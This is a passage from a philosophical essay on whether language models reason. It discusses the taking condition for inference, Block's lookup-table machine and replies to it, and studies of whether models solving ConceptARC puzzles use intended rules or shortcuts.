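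Wright sees only one way to stop the regress, which is that a state might guide thought in line with its content without any further taking. But then some rational steps in thought occur without taking, and there is no evident reason why an inference could not be one of them. The tennis example faces the same difficulty. If the player infers which stroke to hit, the regress continues, and if not, the example shows that a person can respond rationally without taking anything to support the response.

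In place of the condition, Wright proposes that a person infers a conclusion when they accept it for the reason that they accept the premises. He compares this with ordinary action, such as going to the kitchen because one wants a beer and believes there is some in the fridge. The desire and the belief fully explain the trip, without a further judgment that they are good reasons for it. A child or a clever dog can act for reasons without having the concept of a reason. Similarly, what the hide-and-seek player believes about the bicycle explains why he looks elsewhere, and he need not accept any rule of logic.

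Wright admits that bad inferences raise a problem he does not solve. People sometimes reason that if it rained, the streets are wet, and so conclude from the lack of rain that the streets are dry. This is a mistake, since a street cleaner may have wet them. Wright holds that anyone with beliefs must mostly conform to basic rules of inference, but this cannot explain why a step that breaks the rules is still an inference.

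McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, distinguish *treating* premises as support from *taking* them to be support. Someone who walks across a bridge treats it as safe, though they may not think about its safety at all. Similarly, someone who thinks "my keys are in my bag or my jacket, and they're not in my jacket, so they're in my bag" treats the premises as support. McHugh and Way agree that inference involves treating premises as support, but they deny that the person must also represent the support and that this representation must help produce the conclusion.

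They also ask what could make it reasonable to take one's premises to support a conclusion. A detective who infers from fingerprints on the weapon that the butler did it would have to take the fingerprints to support that conclusion. The detective would apparently infer that they do from a general principle about fingerprints, since people do not perceive that one fact supports another.

Valaris defends the condition in *What Reasoning Might Be*, but he thinks that taking one's premises to support a conclusion needs justification, which a seeming does not. In his example, Tom irrationally believes that certain facial spots are a demon's mark and mean death. Tom sees such spots on Bob and concludes that Bob will soon die. The spots are in fact a sign of advanced disease, so they do support his conclusion, but the conclusion is still unjustified because Tom has no good reason to take them as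 a sign of death. A seeming is neither justified nor unjustified, so Tom's taking has to be more like a belief. Boghossian's later version can allow for this, since it traces only the most basic takings to seemings, but Boghossian then has to explain how thinkers derive the others.

McHugh and Way answer the puzzle about "so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think so" by comparing it with "it rained, but I have no reason to believe that it rained", which is equally absurd. In both cases the speaker is going wrong by their own standards, and that is enough to explain the absurdity. We can't explain the second case by supposing that every belief comes with another belief that there is reason for it, because a person would then need infinitely many beliefs. McHugh and Way conclude that inferring *commits* people to the view that their premises support their conclusion, in the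 sense that it would be irrational to infer while doubting this. People can have this commitment without ever considering whether they do.

McHugh and Way also propose that reasoning has the built-in aim of arriving at fitting attitudes. Hlobil (2018), in *Goodness-Fixing Isn't Good Enough*, argues that this theory does not satisfactorily explain what is wrong with reasoning in ways one believes to be bad. If he is right, McHugh and Way need a better theory of reasoning, but their comparison with plain belief still weakens the argument from absurdity for the view that inference requires seeing one's premises as support.

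### Inferences whose basis the thinker cannot identify

Smithies objects that the condition cannot account for much of what people ordinarily know by inference. Suppose you have planned a bike ride with a friend, and the forecast is for rain. You might reason that the friend will cancel if it rains, that it will rain, and that the ride is therefore off. If you know the friend well, you might hear the forecast and conclude at once that the ride is off. Or you might go to bed unsure whether the ride will happen and wake up knowing that it won't. Smithies counts all three as inference, although none requires you to have considered whether the premises support the conclusion.

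Boghossian discusses a similar case, in which someone who has often met Joe and Jerome at conferences is suddenly struck by the thought that they are sleeping together, but cannot say what evidence led to it. Boghossian thinks that past experience caused this intuition, but that the person did not infer it from that experience. Smithies replies that this leaves out how the knowledge depends on other knowledge. If your belief about the forecast had been a baseless guess, the belief you woke up with, that the ride was off, would have been no better.

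Young children and animals are a further problem. A toddler hears the front door open and says "Dada!", and a dog that hears it fetches a ball to play with. Both seem to know who is there, and it is hard to see how they could know it except by inference. Neither has a concept of support. Boghossian's appeal to responsibility does not settle the matter, because toddlers and dogs also *act* for reasons, although nobody blames them for what they do. Smithies suggests that responsibility requires the ability to reflect on one's reasons, which may develop later than the ability to have them.

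In Smithies's example, you can at least recall the forecast if someone asks how you know. In *Inference without Reckoning*, Siegel argues that people can infer something without being able to say what they inferred it from. A customer waiting at the post office is struck by the thought that the clerk is kind. The customer is responding to the clerk's tone of voice, facial expressions and way of handling the packages, but could not identify any of these as the basis for the judgment. Siegel counts the judgment as an inference because how well justified it is depends on what it is based on. For example, if the clerk handles packages gently only out of habit, her gentleness is a poor reason to think she is kind.

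A defender of the taking condition could say that the customer takes *something* about the clerk to show kindness, without knowing what. Siegel answers that the clerk's particular tone and manner produced the judgment, and that this vague thought itself results from responding to them. The defender could instead say that the customer takes exactly those features to show kindness but cannot become aware of doing so. Siegel then asks what such a hidden state would add to the fact that the customer responded to the features. In her view, people can acknowledge support simply by responding to it. She compares this to amusement, since a joke can deserve a laugh from someone who will never work out why it is funny.

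Valaris denies that such judgments are inferences. He argues that misreading a face is more like an optical illusion than like hasty or biased reasoning. That comparison is doubtful for some cases. Someone who thinks a clerk unkind because of her accent is open to a charge of bias, even if they don't know that the accent affected them. Boghossian would say that people are responsible for such biases only once they know they have them. But that concerns when to blame the person, and the judgment rested on a bad reason whether or not they are to blame.

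If Siegel is right, the customer's judgment is an inference even though the customer cannot state the steps, so a judgment can be both intuitive and reasoned. The case that *all* inference requires taking one's premises to support one's conclusion looks weak, since Boghossian has to posit such taking in the quick cases without independent evidence of it, and Wright's argument suggests that some rational steps must occur without it. The requirement remains plausible for explicit reasoning, such as working out a proof.

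If the condition holds, an opaque system reasons only if it takes its premises to support its conclusions. Opacity does not settle whether it does, because a system might grasp that support even if nobody outside can trace its workings, and explaining those workings to outsiders would not give it that grasp. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) considers the condition for language models and observes that taking sounds psychologically sophisticated, although Boghossian denies that it requires thoughts about one's own thoughts. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require less, holding that transitions guided by built-in rules are enough for implicit taking. Boghossian excludes machines because people do not hold them responsible for their reasoning, but this reason would apply equally to a machine whose every step was easy to follow. If the condition does not hold, a system can reason without grasping that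 its premises support its conclusions, and so without being able to report that they do. It must still reach its conclusions because of its premises in the right way, and Boghossian, Wright and Smithies all leave open what the right way is.

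## The view that behaviour is enough

Defenders of the behavioural view hold that a thinker reasons if it responds correctly and would do so in other possible situations, whatever happens inside it. Everyday practice supports this view, since people judge whether a colleague can reason by what the colleague says and does.

Block (1981) rejects the view but gives one of the best arguments for it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He imagines that people meet Martians, trade with them, publish their papers and enjoy their films. Psychologists from both planets then find that Martian and human minds work by very different mechanisms. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians lack intelligence, by which he means thought or reason. If minds with such different mechanisms can both reason, perhaps the mechanism is irrelevant to whether a system reasons.

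### From Turing's test to reasoning models

In 1637 the philosopher René Descartes wrote that one could always tell a machine from a person, because no machine could respond sensibly to everything people said to it. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing described a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person in other rooms. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Turing proposed asking whether a machine could pass this test instead of whether machines can think. He considered the two questions close enough for the purpose, though he did not say they were the same. He also accepted that a machine might think and still fail, because its thinking could be so unlike a person's that the judge would notice.

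Judges can also be too generous. Block describes a program of about 200 lines, written by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone told it "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary wanted to talk to it in private and asked him to leave the room.

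Block therefore removes the judge and states the view in the strongest form he can. In this version, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. The word "capacity" means that people who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid can still count as intelligent. The word "any" means that the result does not depend on whether somebody thinks of a clever question.

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that one can predict a chess computer's next move from its physics or its program, but that it is usually easier to treat the computer as a player that wants to win, knows the position and chooses accordingly. He called this strategy the *intentional stance*, and held that anything whose behaviour it predicts reliably and in detail really does have beliefs and desires. On this view, once the strategy works, there is no further question about whether the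 computer really concluded that its queen was in danger.

Kempt and Lavie apply the behavioural view to reasoning models. They describe reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, and argue that a system can have this ability by imitating how people think aloud. A reasoning model can build on the steps it has written, catch some of its mistakes and try another approach. People also learn to reason by copying others, and they often use a method without grasping the principle behind it. Kempt and Lavie concede that the models lack common sense, that they easily fail on unusual inputs, and that one wrong step can spoil everything after it. They call what the models do "simulated reasoning" and count it as part of what people do when they reason.

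They also write that one could classify the models in this way "without any further information about the system". This claim is weaker than it sounds, because it makes good behaviour a provisional reason to call something a reasoner and leaves open that examining the system's internals could change the classification.

Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, judges whether a system reasons by whether it regularly draws reasonable conclusions about many subjects, such as physical objects, other people's aims and numbers, and does so by more than memorisation. In 2024 he asked a version of GPT-4 what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short. It answered that the roll would move towards the low side and might stop against an obstacle or fall off the edge. Mastery of language alone would not produce such an answer. Rothschild imagines a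 "fluent idiot" that, when asked why American states have different birds as mascots, replies that birds build nests in many states. Psychologists already attribute reasoning to infants and animals based on behaviour, such as where an infant looks or what it reaches for.

Rothschild answers that critics who object that language models lack the right mental states are using the word "reason" in a different sense. He requires only that a model produce sensible conclusions, in what he calls "the mechanical sense of spitting them out". This makes his claim easy to defend, but it avoids the dispute, because his opponents agree that the models produce reasonable conclusions and doubt that this is enough for reasoning.

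Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, extends the behavioural view to explanation by treating it as one more task, which a system does well if the explanations it produces are correct. Critics complain that language models cannot explain themselves because, when asked for reasons, they do not report their activations. Choi replies that someone who asks "Why did you say that?" wants considerations that would make sense of the answer, not such a report, and that people who offer these considerations do not report what their neurons did either.

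If Choi is right, a system can meet the explainability requirement just by justifying its answers well. But then the guesser's later reply, "17 × 23", would meet it too. The requirement was about the grounds on which a system reached its conclusion, but Choi's standard tests whether the system can defend that conclusion.

### Block's table machine

Block's objection is a machine that converses perfectly and does nothing but look things up. He builds it as follows:

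1. Take every string of sentences that people could type one after another in an hour. English has a finite number of words, so the number of strings is finite, though enormous.
2. Keep the strings that read as conversations in which one party, the machine's, always replies sensibly. A large team of programmers makes the selection. To keep the replies consistent, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
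3. Record these strings on tape.
4. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
5. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues in this way until the hour is up.

On the behavioural view, this machine is intelligent because it can reply sensibly to anything. Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. The machine is a vastly larger version of the table reader from the prime-number example. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a doctrine he calls *psychologism*.

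Block does not require a reasoner to work as people do. His example rules out only one kind of process, so the Martians still count as reasoners. He says the machine is unintelligent because what it does with the tape is so simple, not because it relies on its programmers. In his view, it would be just as unintelligent if the same tape had come into existence by a cosmic accident.

Block uses a story about chess to argue that he is not giving the word "intelligent" a new meaning. Jones plays two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by copying each grandmaster's moves onto the other's board, a trick he read about in a comic book. Anyone who learns this stops taking his play as a sign of intelligence without changing what they mean by the word, because ordinary usage already allows that good performance can mislead.

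### The size of the table

The table grows at a rate that is hard to picture. Suppose that a conversation has 100 positions and that any of 50,000 tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model handles, can fill each one. The number of possible strings is

50,000¹⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁷⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁷⁰.

The observable universe contains some 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store 10³⁹⁰ strings. A hundred tokens make only a short paragraph.

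Most of these strings are gibberish, which the programmers would leave out. Block estimates the number of sensible conversations by assuming that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation takes 100 of them, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. He also describes a smaller machine that stores a branching tree with a single reply to each remark. The number of branches then depends only on the interrogator's 50 sentences, but it is still 10⁷⁵⁰.

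Choi estimates that a large language model has about 10¹² weights, which is far too few to store a reply for every possible conversation. So when a model replies sensibly to a long and unfamiliar message, it cannot be reading out a stored conversation. Rothschild similarly argues that there is not enough training text in the world for models to work by copying whole exchanges. This doesn't show that models reason, since a system could also produce such replies by combining a modest store of patterns with some tricks.

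### Replies to Block

In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014) argues that the machine is physically impossible. He calculates the longest test that a table could cover. English carries at least about 5 bits of information per word, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and people speak about 200 words a minute. A conversation therefore carries about 16.7 bits a second, so after *t* seconds there are about 2^(16.7*t*) different conversations, and the table needs at least one bit for each.

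Shieber then supposes the machine has a store the size of the universe, with one bit in every cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, which grossly overestimates what matter can hold. The store would contain about 2⁶¹⁰ bits, and 610 divided by 16.7 gives a test of about 37 seconds. Making the universe ten times as wide would add less than a second to the test.

Even this limit is too high, because a signal from the far end of such a store would take billions of years to arrive. If the signal has to arrive before the test is over, the limit drops to about 27 seconds. For a machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic storage density of a terabit per cubic centimetre, it is less than six seconds.

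Block had already answered an objection of this kind in 1981. His argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, not that anyone could build it. He takes the behavioural view to be a claim about what intelligence is, which a single conceivable counterexample would refute. He adds that if matter somewhere were infinitely divisible, the tapes could fit inside a head. The laws that prevent anyone from building the machine concern storage and the speed of light, not thinking.

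Both arguments can succeed, because they address different claims. If the behavioural view is a definition of reasoning, Block's example counts against it, and no calculation about storage can answer it. Shieber's calculation supports the weaker claim that, in this universe, a long and sensible conversation is excellent evidence of something better than a table. Block's machine does not threaten that claim, because it cannot exist. Critics of the test say that intelligence needs something besides good behaviour, and Shieber argued in an earlier article that the test can reveal whether it is present.

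According to Block, Dennett proposed redefining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly by a method that avoids an exponential explosion, meaning that the resources it needs do not multiply with every added step. The table fails this condition. Block replies that the change gives up the behavioural view, because it sets a condition on what goes on inside the system. He also finds the condition ambiguous. Some version of his machine might meet it if the method only has to postpone the explosion for long enough. If the method has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, since nobody knows whether human thinking does.

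Block's first point also applies to the recent defenders. Rothschild requires that a system do more than memorise. Kempt and Lavie speak of one's *own* intellectual capacity, which the table machine arguably lacks. Choi offers an exact version of such a condition, the ratio

log₂ *N* / *C*,

where *N* is the number of independent outputs a system can produce and *C* is the length of its full description in bits. For a table, *C* grows in step with the number of entries while the logarithm hardly grows, so the ratio sinks towards zero. The school method for multiplication takes about 800 bits to write down, including the small multiplication table it uses. It covers about 10²ⁿ pairs of *n*-digit numbers, so its ratio is about 6.6*n*/800, which rises without limit as the numbers get longer. Choi says that a system *knows* a domain when the ratio rises in this way, and *memorises* when it sinks.

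This is a useful way to tell a method from a list, but it is not purely behavioural. As Choi acknowledges, two systems can give identical outputs over any finite range and still fall into different classes, because one system's description must grow to cover a larger range while the other's stays the same length.

In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Ben-Yami (2005) defends behaviourism without any such amendment. He argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, and that the example therefore supports a form of behaviourism. He cites Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

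Ben-Yami's reply works only if a reasoner can say or do something that the machine cannot. The machine cannot discuss this morning's news, because its programmers finished the tape before it happened, but Block points out that an intelligent castaway could not discuss it either. The machine also stops responding when its tape runs out, but people stop responding when they die. A more promising difference is that people connect words with things. Someone who says that it is raining may also pick up an umbrella, while the machine only types. Block answers with a robot whose movements are also programmed in advance. Limiting how fine a difference eyes and ears can detect need not make their owner less intelligent, and it makes the number of possible sequences of sights and sounds in a given time finite. Programmers could then, in principle, list a suitable movement for each sequence. If that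 is right, no difference in behaviour remains within the time limit, and Ben-Yami's reply fails against the robot.

Block's case is weaker against machines that are not tables. He describes a computer that predicts what a person would say by calculating the path of every particle in their body. It doesn't need storage that grows exponentially, and he suggests it only mimics thinking. But he admits his argument here is incomplete, and the conclusion is much less obvious than it was for the tape, because the calculation would track every event in the person's brain, including whatever events make up their reasoning.

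### Correct answers and how systems reach them

Real models are neither tables nor particle simulators, and researchers have tried to infer what they are doing from where they succeed and fail. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), a study at Apple, compared reasoning models with similar models that do not write a long chain of thought, such as DeepSeek's R1 with its V3. It used puzzles whose difficulty could be adjusted, for example by adding disks, checkers or blocks. On easy puzzles the ordinary models did as well or better, and on medium ones the reasoning models did better. On the hardest puzzles the accuracy of both fell to zero, although the reasoning models reached zero only at a higher difficulty.

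Many readers took the collapse as a sign that the models had never been reasoning. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), written mostly by Anthropic's model Claude Opus according to its human co-author, disputes this. It argues that the scoring did not distinguish an inability to solve a puzzle from a limit on how much a model can write, that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that the length of a solution is a poor measure of how hard it is to find.

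The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves a stack of disks between three pegs, shows why the length of a problem matters. With *n* disks the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. The same method works for any number of disks and fits in a few lines. But if each move takes ten tokens to write, the full solution for fifteen disks takes more than 300,000. A system could know the method perfectly and still run out of room to write the solution. Choi similarly observes that people can multiply long numbers reliably with a pencil but fail without one, even though they follow the same rules. So failure on long problems is weak evidence about whether a system reasons on short ones.

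The result also no longer holds for newer models. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that models from GPT-5.5 on do not have this problem, which he attributed to a quirk in the training of older ones. Reasoning models have since solved a famous open problem in mathematics. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati agrees that newer models can follow more steps, though unevenly, but he suspects that they have mostly absorbed more examples rather than learned the underlying procedures. Better scores alone cannot settle that disagreement, because both sides expect them.

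Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) examined correct answers instead of failures in a Santa Fe Institute study, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They tested models on 480 puzzles from a collection called ConceptARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The models received the grids as tables of numbers, with a number for each colour. They had to give the rule in words as well as the finished grid, and the researchers judged whether the rule was the one the puzzle's designers intended.

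OpenAI's o3 got about 76% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or that fitted the examples only through an unintended pattern, compared with about 7% for people. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead looked for the numbers that occurred least often, sorted them and returned the second smallest. This rule fitted all the examples and happened to give the right answer.

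The comparison with people has weaknesses. The researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules people gave for correct answers, and they had no rules for people's wrong answers. People also saw pictures, and nobody has tested whether the same number patterns would mislead them if they saw only numbers.

A solver that uses a shortcut may also still be reasoning. Claude's odd rule was a hypothesis that fitted the evidence, and if the model did apply it to the new grid, it reached its answer by relevant steps. Beger and colleagues describe such rules as a mismatch with the humanlike abstractions that the puzzles are meant to test, not as incorrect. The study does show, however, that a correct grid is poor evidence that the solver used a particular rule.

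Scores can also understate how often a model finds the right rule. When o3 was given the puzzles as images and could run its own programs, it produced the right grid in only 29% of cases but stated the intended rule in 40%. It had often found the rule but failed to apply it.

A larger study, *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, November 2026), tested newer models on 1,600 new puzzles of the same kind. The researchers wrote a program to generate the puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one test grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. It did well on puzzles about the centre of a grid and badly on those that required counting or comparing objects. The study included only models whose weights anyone can download, so the result does not show how the leading commercial models would do.

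The gap between 93% and 23% suggests that the model often used a rule that worked only some of the time. But slips in applying a correct rule also widen the gap, since one wrong cell makes a whole grid wrong. A solver that has the right rule but slips on 5% of grids will get all ten right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

### Which behaviour would rule out a shortcut

Testing on random questions is a poor way to find shortcuts. Suppose a system calls a number prime if it is 2, 3 or 5, or if none of those three divides it. Between 2 and 100, the system is wrong only about 49, 77 and 91, so it scores 97%. Someone who tests it on twenty different numbers chosen at random from that range has about an even chance of finding no mistake, but someone who suspects this shortcut can expose it by asking about 91.

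The most informative questions are therefore those where a shortcut and the proper method give different answers. In the grid puzzles, testers could change which number stands for which colour. A person looking at the picture would see no difference, but Claude's rule about the second-smallest number would often give a different result. Preliminary experiments by Beger and colleagues on two related collections of puzzles suggest that models depend on the standard numbering.

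Testers also need questions whose answers the system cannot have stored. ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so its puzzles may have been in the models' training data. The reasoning models that Mondorf and colleagues tested averaged 54% on the old puzzles and 31% on new ones, although the new ones may also be harder. In arithmetic, questions with unstored answers are easy to find, since there are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers to multiply. Choi argues that a single question outside the stored range is enough to expose a system that only looks up answers in a table. A correct answer to such a question would not rule out every shortcut, so testers should ask many questions that require the same rule and vary the details that are irrelevant to it.

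Giving the system more examples also helps, because fewer wrong rules will fit them. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network on three examples of each puzzle, and it solved all ten test grids in 2% of the puzzles. When they trained it on 24 examples of each, it solved all ten in 58%.

No finite set of questions excludes every possible shortcut, but a shortcut has to change to keep passing harder tests. The rule about 2, 3 and 5 first fails at 49. If the system also checks 7, it first fails at 121, and if it then checks 11, at 169. With 13 and 17 added, it gets 391 right. A system that keeps extending the list of primes as far as each new number requires is doing trial division, which is no longer a shortcut.

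Consistent success on a wide range of well-chosen questions can therefore be strong evidence that a system has a general method, even if nobody can see inside it. It is much weaker evidence of which method the system uses. A system that tested whether numbers are prime in some other way would give the same answers as the factor-finder, but for different reasons.

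## The view that the right internal process is enough, explained or not

On the process view, whether a system reasons depends on the method it uses. Behaviour can show that a system has a general method without showing which one. Defenders of this view reject the behavioural view because they agree with Block that a machine could reply perfectly by looking everything up, without reasoning. They also reject the explainability requirement, because the factor-finder still did the division even though the scratch paper burned.

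The view needs an account of which internal processes count as reasoning. Boghossian's taking condition is one candidate, but it is hard to see how quick, everyday inferences meet it. Other philosophers require less, but they disagree about whether the process must follow logical rules or can consist of judging how similar two situations are.

### Rules built into the mind

Suppose you are so absorbed in a book that you don't notice the door of your flat opening and closing. When you look up, you believe that your roommate is home. She is seldom there, and your nosy landlord is usually the one who opens the door, but you know that he is abroad. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum find it plausible that you inferred who it was, using what you knew about the landlord, without being aware of the sound or of the inference. Association alone would more likely have brought the landlord to mind, since an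 association is a link that makes one thought bring up another, typically because the two have occurred together.

They call the basic kind of inference a *bare inferential transition*. A step from one mental state to another is of this kind if it meets three conditions:

1. Both states are *discursive*, which means that they are made of parts in the way sentences are. "Bananas are often yellow" divides into meaningful parts in some places and not in others, whereas any piece of a picture of a banana still shows part of the scene.
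2. The system has a built-in rule that leads from states with the structure of the first to states with the structure of the second.
3. Nothing else intervenes to cause the step.

One such rule leads from "x is F" and "if x is F, then x is G" to "x is G". Someone thinks that 391 is divisible by 17, and that if 391 is divisible by 17, it is not prime. These thoughts have the structure the rule requires, so the person's mind produces the thought that 391 is not prime. The rule applies to any subject because it ignores what F and G stand for. A mind might also have a routine that goes straight from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would not count this as inference, because the routine is tied to one subject and is not a rule of logic.

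Thinkers need not believe the rule or represent it in any way, which avoids the regress that troubled Boghossian. A rule is built in if the system would always make the step when suitable premises came up, unless something at a lower level interfered, such as a lack of memory or a blow to the head. Having the rule doesn't depend on how often the system gets the step right, since a damaged mind might have the rule and rarely manage to apply it, and another mind might regularly reach the same conclusions without it.

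A built-in rule could also be bad. The philosophers Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager point out in *How LLMs Might Think* that a mind could have a rule leading from "if it rained, the streets are wet" and "the streets are wet" to "it rained". Steps that followed this rule would still be inferences. This is one answer to the question of how a step that breaks the rules of logic can be an inference, which Wright left open.

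Thinkers need not approve of the step either. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum imagine a logician who argues that the ordinary rule for "if" is invalid. Her mind still applies the rule, so when she thinks that apples are red and that red things are coloured, she infers that apples are coloured. If asked for her grounds, she would deny that the first two thoughts support the conclusion. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call a step a *rich* inferential transition when the thinker is disposed to endorse it by thinking "F, therefore G", but even a rich transition need not be conscious.

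Conversely, someone can give an excellent reason for a conclusion even if that reason played no part in reaching it. For example, a person who has often reasoned from "this is red" to "this is coloured" may come to link the two thoughts directly. According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, the step may still feel like an inference after it has become an association.

### Evidence for the rules, and a difficulty with induction

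Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite an experiment in which Reverberi and colleagues showed people a sentence of the form "if p, then q" for two and a half seconds. They then showed p for a twentieth of a second, masked so that people were not aware of it. This made q easier to process, but showing q in the same way did not make p easier to process. A two-way association between p and q would have helped in both cases. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum take the result as evidence that the mind applied the rule without awareness.

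However, *Literal Perceptual Inference*, a paper on whether perception involves inference, argues that associations should naturally run in one direction. A connection between two nerve cells grows stronger when the second fires just after the first, but this does not strengthen a connection in the other direction. If reading "if p, then q" sets up a one-way association from p to q, the experiment does not show that a rule was involved.

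The same paper raises a difficulty about induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to what is likely. How strongly rain supports the conclusion that the streets are wet depends on how often streets are wet when it rains. The strength of a learned association between rain and wet streets depends on the same proportion, so there may be no difference between the inference and the association. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hope to handle induction with a language-like mental code that includes terms for probability, but they rely on others to work this out.

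*Literal Perceptual Inference* instead counts a step as inference if it belongs to a kind that tends to lead from truths to truths, whatever the structure of the states. On this account, some neural networks already infer. In 1983, Hinton and Sejnowski described one in which each unit represents either a piece of evidence or a hypothesis. The hypothesis units switch on or off with probabilities that depend on the other units. As the network settles, it weighs the hypotheses against the evidence as probability theory prescribes, without sentence-like states or rules of logic.

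### Judging by likeness

The philosopher Cameron Buckner wants an account of inference that covers animals, which have no language. Kever (2017), in *Do animals think rationally?*, describes Buckner's example of lions in Africa's Selous Game Reserve. Lions seldom hunt giraffes, because a giraffe's kick can crush a lion's skull, but these lions have reportedly learned that giraffes can get stuck or trip in a sandy river bed.

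On Buckner's account, a lioness who sees a giraffe in the river bed judges that the situation is like earlier ones in which a hunt succeeded, and she acts on that judgment. She must be flexible, since a giraffe is dangerous on firm ground but can be caught in deep sand, but she does not need a rule of logic. She can also make an inference and be wrong. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager imagine that a storm has left the sand slightly too shallow to trap a giraffe's legs, and that the lioness cannot see the difference and gets kicked in the head.

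A lioness with two separate habits, avoiding giraffes on firm ground and attacking them in sand, would behave the same way, so Buckner needs more evidence than this story. According to Kever, he reviews earlier research and argues that some animals have an internal signal of how confident they are in a judgment and can use it to choose between options. Two fixed habits would not give the lioness such a signal.

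Buckner treats inference as a refined form of association, with no sharp line between the two. *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* similarly proposes a continuum from merely causal transitions to conscious inferences in language. Newen and Sreckovic argue in *Rethinking Inference* that inference does not require language or explicitly following rules, since several species succeed at nonverbal reasoning tasks. If there is a continuum, some systems may be borderline cases, and there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether they reason.

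### Applying the accounts to language models

Bare inferential transitions require language-like states, and Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager cite studies suggesting that language models lack them. The models do not seem to use variables, which can stand for anything, as x does in the rule for "if". They are also limited in how they can combine familiar parts in new ways. Even if researchers found language-like states in a model, the steps between those states might be associations that ignore their structure.

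A chain of thought consists of sentences, so a model that writes "17 × 23 = 391, so 391 is not prime" moves from one language-like item to another. But the account also requires that the structure of the first sentence lead to the second through a built-in rule, and we cannot tell from the text alone whether it does.

Consistency cannot show that a model has the right internal process either. Suppose a model does well on Højer's measures and assigns a probability of at least 90% to the conclusion that follows by the rule, however the premises are worded. It might have the rule and sometimes fail to apply it, or it might have learned many separate associations that usually give the right result. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would count only the first as inference.

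Networks have a better chance of satisfying Buckner's account. Buckner does not count it as an objection in itself that they handle new cases by their similarity to training examples, which was Świechowski's complaint. Buckner cares more about whether a model can interpret the same cue differently in different contexts and can use a signal of its own confidence.

### Stoljar and Zhang's argument that ChatGPT does not think

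Inferring is a kind of thinking, so a system that does not think does not reason either. Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue as follows:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational, because thinkers are rational by nature.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational, because it does not respond correctly to its evidence.
3. So ChatGPT does not think.

Being rational here means drawing conclusions that one's premises entail or support in most cases. As Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager explain the argument, the second premise depends on what a language model's beliefs would be about. Its evidence would be about which words tend to follow which. If it concluded from this that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the Moon, it would be confusing words with the things they stand for. If it instead drew conclusions only about words, those inferences might be correct.

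This premise is doubtful because facts about words can be evidence about the world. If thousands of independent writers name Armstrong as the first person on the Moon, that is a good reason to believe he was. A model's internal states might also be about more than words. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein hypothesise that a model's activations refer to things in the world and can be true or false. They cite a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could tell from its activations what was on each square, with an error rate of 1.7%.

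Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager attack the first premise instead. Stoljar and Zhang defend it by imagining a being whose beliefs never support one another, and suggest that this being is better described as not thinking than as always irrational. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager reply that a teacher who finds a bad inference in a pupil's work does not conclude that the pupil made no inference. They argue that irrational beings likewise make bad inferences, and that anything that makes inferences thinks.

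Something can fail to be rational without making bad inferences; a stone, for example, makes no inferences at all. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager therefore distinguish the *irrational*, which infers badly, from the *arational*, which does not infer. They hold that language models are arational but might still think, and that any such thinking is probably only association, as when the word "unscrupulous" makes a person think of lawyers.

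### Which interventions can change a step

The conclusion rests on a test that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also propose for distinguishing inferences, which respond to reasons, from associations, which respond only to conditioning. Someone who learns that bananas are really red, and that a prank had misled them, will stop inferring that something is yellow from the fact that it is a banana. But someone who was sick after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, may still feel nauseous at its smell after learning that that serving had been poisoned.

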